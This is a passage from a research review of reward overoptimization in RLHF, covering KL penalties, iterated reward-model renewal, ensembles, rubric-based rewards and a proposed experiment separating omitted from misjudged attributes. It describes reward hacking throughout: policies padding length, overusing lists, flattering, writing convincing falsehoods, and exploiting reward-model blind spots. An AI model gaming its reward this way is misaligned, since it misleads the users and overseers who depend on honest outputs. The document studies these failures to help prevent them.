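Holding a language model's omitted attributes fixed requires knowing what they are. The usual substitute is a KL penalty, which discourages every kind of change. In theory, the penalty determines only how far optimization goes along the same curve. In the example about detail, the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus λ times KL is the tilted policy with μ = 1/λ. A penalty of λ = 0.4 stops optimization at μ = 2.5, the peak of the curve, while λ = 0.2 lets it continue to μ = 5, where the whole gain has been lost.

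This fits the earlier finding of Gao and colleagues that adding a penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve gold reward at a given KL distance. PPO also limits how far each update can move from the recent policy. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

If a penalty only sets the stopping point, a strong one can also stop a policy too soon. This may have happened when Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding penalty in their own training method. The gold rating peaked at 357 with the strongest penalty and at 1122 with the weakest, which was one-fiftieth the size of the strongest.

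Sources disagree on whether the KL penalty changes the curve itself. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that the method of relaxing the penalty in stages also affects gold reward. It compares weakening the penalty on a fixed schedule with periodically resetting the starting point from which the penalty measures distance. In theory both lead to the same policy at each stage, but resetting gave higher gold reward.

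The omitted-attribute model suggests a different weakness, which is that a KL penalty restrains harmless changes as much as harmful ones. Under Proposition 2, only changes to the attributes the proxy omits need to be restrained. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related criticism that optimizing with a penalty still maximizes the same faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies.

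Constraining the policy more selectively does seem to work better. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that keeps the policy close to the kinds of response in the reward model's training data, instead of close to the initial policy. Gold reward kept rising at KL distances where it fell under an ordinary penalty. This is good evidence that the direction in which the policy moves matters as well as the distance, but weaker evidence that omitted attributes are the cause, because staying near the training data should also reduce ordinary scoring errors.

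### Renewing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy. By their Proposition 4, true utility keeps rising if the designer regularly rebuilds the proxy from the attributes that currently affect true utility most, and if the robot is efficient and makes only small changes between updates. The guarantee lasts until an omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy.

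For a language model, the practical equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. If earlier optimization has made answers hard to read, many of these comparisons will depend on readability, so the new reward model can learn to reward it.

Renewal can help even if the reward model can't represent the missing attribute. Suppose the proxy in the example about detail must remain a straight line in x. Once the policy's average x is μ, the line that best fits gold reward there has slope 1 − 0.4μ. This slope is 1 at the start, 0.2 at μ = 2 and zero at μ = 2.5, where gold reward peaks. A regularly refitted proxy therefore stops the policy at the peak, although it still ignores readability.

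Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model in this way without collecting new labels. They weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the original to produce that pair of responses, and retrain at intervals. This beat standard PPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task, but it can't work once the policy has moved too far from the original. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical pair of responses from the new policy needs a weight of nearly 500 million (the square of the 22,000-fold rise in probability for one response), and a dataset of ordinary size will contain hardly any such pairs.

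#### How much renewal should help

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the gain. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)]. The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so renewal adds βd log k. It reduces only the loss that β describes and leaves α alone.

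With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round reaches its peak of 1.8 at d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give 4.3. The formula also implies that k rounds multiply the height of the peak by k if the policy can move k times as far. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail once the rounds become too short. The limit of 1.41d on any policy's gain gives a rough idea of when this happens. With these coefficients and normally distributed gold rewards, 13 rounds covering d = 4.5 would exceed that limit.

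The omitted-attribute model instead predicts diminishing returns. Each good round brings the sensitivities closer together, which leaves less to gain in the next round, so α should shrink from round to round. In the recommender example, if the first round stops at the peak, there is nothing left to gain in a second round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Overoptimization became milder with each round. In the first, gold reward dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at long distances. But for most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

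Diminishing returns fit the omitted-attribute model better than they fit constant coefficients. But they don't favor omission over error, because each new reward model also corrects earlier scoring mistakes, probably the largest first. Part of the improvement also comes from extra data. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but it gave the final reward model four times as much data as the first. Using only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still clearly beat a single round, so fresh comparisons help even without more data.

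#### Whether the damage can be undone

Wolf and colleagues' most successful procedure differs from both theories because it restarted from the initial policy each round, so distances did not add up across rounds as the formula of Gao and colleagues assumes. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

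This clearly does not match the omitted-attribute model, in which overoptimization is easy to reverse. A recommender that has cut diversity and well-being to 1 each has a utility of 16. Utility is now most sensitive to those attributes, so optimizing a new proxy that includes them returns utility to 20. But when real policies are optimized too far, their responses become less varied, and a policy that always writes nearly the same answer gives the next round little to select from. The model's "state" does not represent this loss of variety.

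The failure doesn't contradict Proposition 4, which requires short steps between updates, because each round here went far past the peak before the proxy changed. But more frequent updates may not be enough to prevent failure. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods, which alternate between updating the reward model and the policy, collapse after some number of batches, and that its own method needed an extra adjustment to avoid collapse.

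Part of the reason may be that the policy now influences its own proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who knows the true sensitivities chooses each new proxy, but in practice the new reward model learns from the policy's outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can create a feedback loop, in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model and retraining on the policy's outputs reinforces the error. The paper's proposed correction penalizes the policy for steering the next reward model toward such errors, and it prevented the collapse in tests that included a 1-billion-parameter language model.

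In the smaller experiments, collapse was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true utility. The refitted straight line in the example about detail avoids this problem because one feature is enough to show which direction is currently better. With many features, a reward model that can't represent all of them may fit the current responses well and still move the policy in the wrong direction.

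## Do reward models omit attributes or misjudge them?

Collecting more comparisons can correct a reward model that misjudges an attribute, but not one that cannot detect it. A gold-reward curve doesn't show which of these faults a reward model has. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the fault themselves or examined what the trained policies did.

### Both models read the same text

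The gold-reward experiments are not well suited to studying omitted attributes. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the proxy and the gold model share an architecture and read the same prompts and responses, so the proxy has access to all the text that the gold model's score depends on. Unlike a publication count, which contains no information about originality, these proxies don't lack information about any scored attribute by design.

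An attribute can still drop out because the proxy is too small to compute it or because the comparisons contain too little evidence about it. The evidence is weakest when two attributes nearly always occur together. Suppose length and informativeness each have a standard deviation of 1 across the initial policy's responses, with a correlation of 0.95. Their sum then has a variance of 3.9, and their difference has a variance of only 0.1. For the same precision, estimating how much people value one over the other takes about 39 times as many comparisons as estimating how much they value the two together. With too few comparisons, a reward model may put all the weight on length and still rank the initial policy's responses almost perfectly. It will then reward a policy for making answers longer without making them more informative.

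Even then, the reward model probably doesn't omit informativeness completely. If it gives informativeness any positive weight, it is a trade-off proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't strictly apply.

Equal scores don't prove omission either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. This could happen even if the reward model gives credit for validity, because it may fail to detect the flaw.

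Omission is most plausible earlier, when people label the data. Gao and colleagues note that labelers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The synthetic experiment leaves out this gap between labels and intentions, so the most carefully measured curves come from a setting that excludes the most likely source of omission.

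### Proxies built with a known fault

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested reward functions with known faults outside language models. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game). Some proxies gave the right terms the wrong weights, some replaced one concept with a related one, and one monitored only part of the road. They trained agents on these proxies and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, the precision of actions and the noise in observations.

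More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly once agents reached a certain capability. Wrong weights were the mildest fault, lowering true reward in only one of four cases. One of the failures was a pandemic proxy that omitted political cost. Another proxy rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, and capable agents raised the average by keeping cars from joining the highway.

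These abrupt drops are compatible with the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues, which track KL distance rather than capability. The drops suggest that an omission can stay harmless until an agent becomes able to exploit it. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this when they compared two policy sizes, but a comparison of only two sizes could easily miss a threshold.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a faulty proxy that rewarded only three surface features: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. During training, proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while true reward stayed close to zero.

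Accuracy fell by 43 points while the true-reward line stayed flat. True reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no usable answer. Before training, the model was right 50 percent of the time and wrong about 40 percent, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it was right 7 percent of the time, wrong about 4 percent, and otherwise gave no usable answer, for an average of about 0.035. The average changed little because wrong answers also became rarer, and giving no usable answer scored higher than giving a wrong one. The same policy can therefore produce a plateau or a steep decline, depending on how researchers define the true reward.

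The cause closely resembles the one in the omitted-attribute model. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. Because the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250 and crowded out the answer line. Tokens were explicitly scarce, and the attribute that the proxy ignored fell almost to its lower bound, as in Theorem 1. Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the model also learned to avoid answering, and they ran only one random seed.

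The early gain is missing, though. On a smaller test set, accuracy was 50 percent at step 15, 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45. This proxy's training did not include comparisons of the model's own responses, so it may have ranked them no better than chance.

The fall is also hard to place on the KL axis. Sahoo and Shenk report a KL of about 0.007 nats at step 45, which is probably an average per token rather than per response. If it were per response, training could have changed the probability of any outcome by at most √(KL/2), or 6 percentage points.

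### What learned reward models overrate

Learned rewards can overvalue length too. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length predicted the reward implied by a policy trained with a direct alignment algorithm. Length explained much more of the reward in their 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. The omitted-attribute model doesn't explain why smaller proxies should depend on fewer attributes, and limited capacity would be one reason.

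When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length bias to the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, win rates still fell at large KL distances, perhaps more than without it. Length bias is therefore at most one of several causes of the decline.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) likewise found that correcting for length alone wasn't enough. A reward model that also used scores for several separate attributes did better, and gold reward rose steadily with proxy reward. The omission view predicts this when the missing attributes are added. But under best-of-n, that model performed worse than an ordinary reward model. The attribute scores also added labels, which should reduce misjudgment too.

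#### What averaging can and can't fix

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them, offer a way to tell the two faults apart. Averaging should cancel many of the mistakes that differ from model to model, but the average will still omit any attribute that all the models omit.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

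Ensembles of reward models helped, especially those that combined different pretraining runs. In best-of-n tests on summaries, responses chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the initial policy's responses 85.3 percent of the time on average. That average rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 percent with an ensemble from five runs.

When a policy was trained with reinforcement learning against a single proxy, its score from a larger reward model often fell. When it was trained against an ensemble of proxies from different pretraining runs, that score fell only for the smallest proxy size. This suggests that much of the decline came from errors specific to one model. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies and may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen those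 comparisons rated quality as declining in more cases.

Averaging reward models did not remove every fault. About 8 percent of the responses in the chat data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Preferred and rejected responses had contained lists equally often, so the labels did not favor lists overall. Summaries also doubled in length. These look like shared misjudgments, in which every reward model overrates a feature in responses far from its training data.

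Another task comes closer to omission. Its reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with the source, not whether it was informative, and training on it led policies to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Ensembles brought only small improvements. This is expected if averaging corrects misjudgment but not omission, although one task can't establish that.

#### Richer labels

A reward model can also fail because its labels include too little explanation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories and used the score from a stronger expert model as the true reward. Their proxy judges started from the same model as the policy. One judge learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments, and another learned only the scores. The policy overoptimized the scores-only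 judge sooner, and that judge's agreement with the expert dropped quickly.

Both judges had the full text of the stories, so a hidden attribute can't explain the difference. The written assessments showed the first judge which qualities had earned a score, while the second had to infer them from a number. A quality that the second judge failed to infer would look much like an omitted attribute, but better labels could correct that failure.

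### Using rubrics to tell the faults apart

With a written rubric, researchers can keep the criteria fixed and change the judge, or keep the judge fixed and change the criteria.

*Rubric Dropout* takes the first approach. Its weaker training judge and its stronger gold judge graded the same answers against the same criteria. Late in the medical run, the weaker judge marked about 40 percent of all criteria as met when the stronger judge did not. Both judges' rubrics omit the same things, so the gap between their scores must come from misjudgment.

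The paper's remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. Every step's reward then omits many attributes, yet gold reward fell less from its peak. In the science run, it fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. Because the ignored criteria change at each step, none is missing for long, so the result doesn't show that permanent omission is safe.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) takes the second approach. One judge scored medical answers on two sets of criteria, one of the kind used in training and a held-out set written by physicians. Training a 4-billion-parameter model raised the first score from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut the second from 54.1 to 26.0. Since the same judge gave both scores, the gap must come from what the criteria cover or how the reward combines them.

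Omitted attributes are only part of the problem. The reward added up the criteria, so an answer could make up for a missing emergency referral with several pieces of minor advice. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss, although it added no attributes and changed only how the criteria traded off against each other. Making answers 42 percent shorter recovered almost none of the loss.

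Their full method also adds conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier found a similar reversal and attributed it partly to what their rubrics failed to specify, but this experiment suggests that some of that loss may have come from adding up the criteria.

Before any training, the researchers also measured what raised the original reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed.

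| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The same reward can omit one attribute and undervalue another. The unnecessary test doesn't lower the reward because no criterion forbids it, so the reward truly omits that attribute. Deleting the key advice does lower the reward, but by no more than a paraphrase changes it, so a single named item more than makes up for the loss.

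### A theory that ranks neglected attributes

These edits resemble one method Wang and Huang suggest for estimating the reward weights in their distortion index, which is to make small changes to responses and observe the score. Wang and Huang treat a reward model as an incomplete performance measure, like one an employer might use to set a worker's pay.

The index predicts which dimensions an optimized policy will overdo and which it will neglect. For example, it predicts sycophancy if raters favor pleasing answers over correct ones more than the designer would, and padding if longer answers score higher but the designer values brevity.

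A further prediction is that giving the same model more tools will lower quality on the dimensions that nobody evaluates. An agent's quality depends on how well its tools work together as well as on each tool separately, so the number of dimensions grows roughly as the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact and evaluators can cover two dimensions per tool, they can cover at most 62 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 8 percent with 100.

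Wang and Huang ran no experiments and left testing these predictions to future work. Sycophancy and padding were already well known, so they illustrate the theory without testing it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a test because it used edits to measure the reward's incentives before training, and those incentives matched what the trained policies later did. But it didn't estimate the true weights, which the index also requires.

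The theory also fits poorly with reward models that take the whole response as input. A single score can depend on every dimension, as a weighted sum does, and Wang and Huang's own formulas give each measured dimension a separate weight. Yet they argue that a single score measures only one dimension, however complex the model that produces it. If a reward model gives some weight to every dimension, none is wholly unmeasured, so the theorem about unmeasured dimensions no longer applies, though the index can still rank the distortions.

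### An experiment that would separate the views

Existing work supplies parts of a better test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) models a true reward that depends on a few causal attributes, while the reward model can also use spurious ones. In its formal argument, the attributes are yes-or-no variables, not scores for real text. In their synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues set the size and location of the proxy's error but not its cause.

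*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calculates exact curves for a choice among five outputs, with a proxy that overrates the two rarest. As optimization increases, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The outputs have no attributes, so the example doesn't show whether the proxy omits an attribute or misjudges one.

The missing ingredient is a gold reward with known parts. Researchers could choose eight attributes of an answer, such as correctness, completeness and ease of reading, and have a fixed model score each one. Gold reward would be the sum of the eight scores. After sampling and scoring several thousand responses per prompt, they could calculate best-of-n curves for three kinds of proxy:

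- the sum of only seven of the scores
- the sum of all eight scores with the wrong weights
- a reward model trained on too few comparisons, with labels from the full gold reward

The first two proxies involve no learning, so they can't contain scoring mistakes.

The earlier example about detail and ease of reading shows how the curves might differ. In that example, gold reward is x − 0.2(x² − 1), where x is the amount of detail and the second term is ease of reading. Suppose a proxy multiplies the second term by w. Tilting toward this proxy with strength t keeps x normally distributed, with mean t/(1 + 0.4wt) and variance 1/(1 + 0.4wt). This gives the following average gold rewards.

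| Weight on ease of reading, w | 3.1 nats | 8 nats | 12.5 nats | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (omitted) | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.5 (too low) | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1.5 (too high) | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

At 3.1 nats, where the omission curve peaks, all four proxies give similar results. The curves separate only well past that point, so the experiment would need far more optimization than finding a peak requires. Giving ease of reading too much weight leads to a lower plateau but never causes a marked decline.

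A reward model trained on too few comparisons would have a weight that is wrong by chance. In some runs the weight would be too low and gold reward would fall, while in others it would be too high and gold reward would level off early. An ensemble could remove the decline, since two proxies with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 average to the correct weight of 1. It would not help if both proxies omitted ease of reading, because their average would omit it too.

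The final step would be to train ordinary reward models of several sizes on plenty of comparisons and see which pattern they follow. If the omission view is right, small reward models should resemble the first row of the table. Gold reward should keep falling at long distances, however many labels or ensemble members the researchers add, and the same attribute should get worse in every run. Adding that attribute's score to the proxy should remove most of the decline in gold reward.

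If scoring errors cause the decline in gold reward, both the curves and the attributes that get worse should vary between runs. More labels and larger ensembles should make the decline shallower. If the errors are also independent of quality, gold reward under best-of-n should never end below its starting level.

Omitting each of the eight attributes in turn would help test Neth's objection. If the theorems alone determine little about the course of optimization, the eight curves should have no common shape. Some might rise throughout, some might peak, and others might fall from the first step, depending on how the missing attribute varies with the other seven. Eight curves with similar peaks would count against this view, at least for text.

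The same design could include the gap between labels and intentions that the 2022 experiment left out. The correctness score could draw on a reference document that the reward model is not given, so that some false answers look exactly like true ones. A large reward model with enough data could learn how often answers that look a certain way are correct. Gold reward under best-of-n should then level off early without falling. Reinforcement learning could still lower it, because the policy could learn to write convincing falsehoods that were rare among the initial responses.
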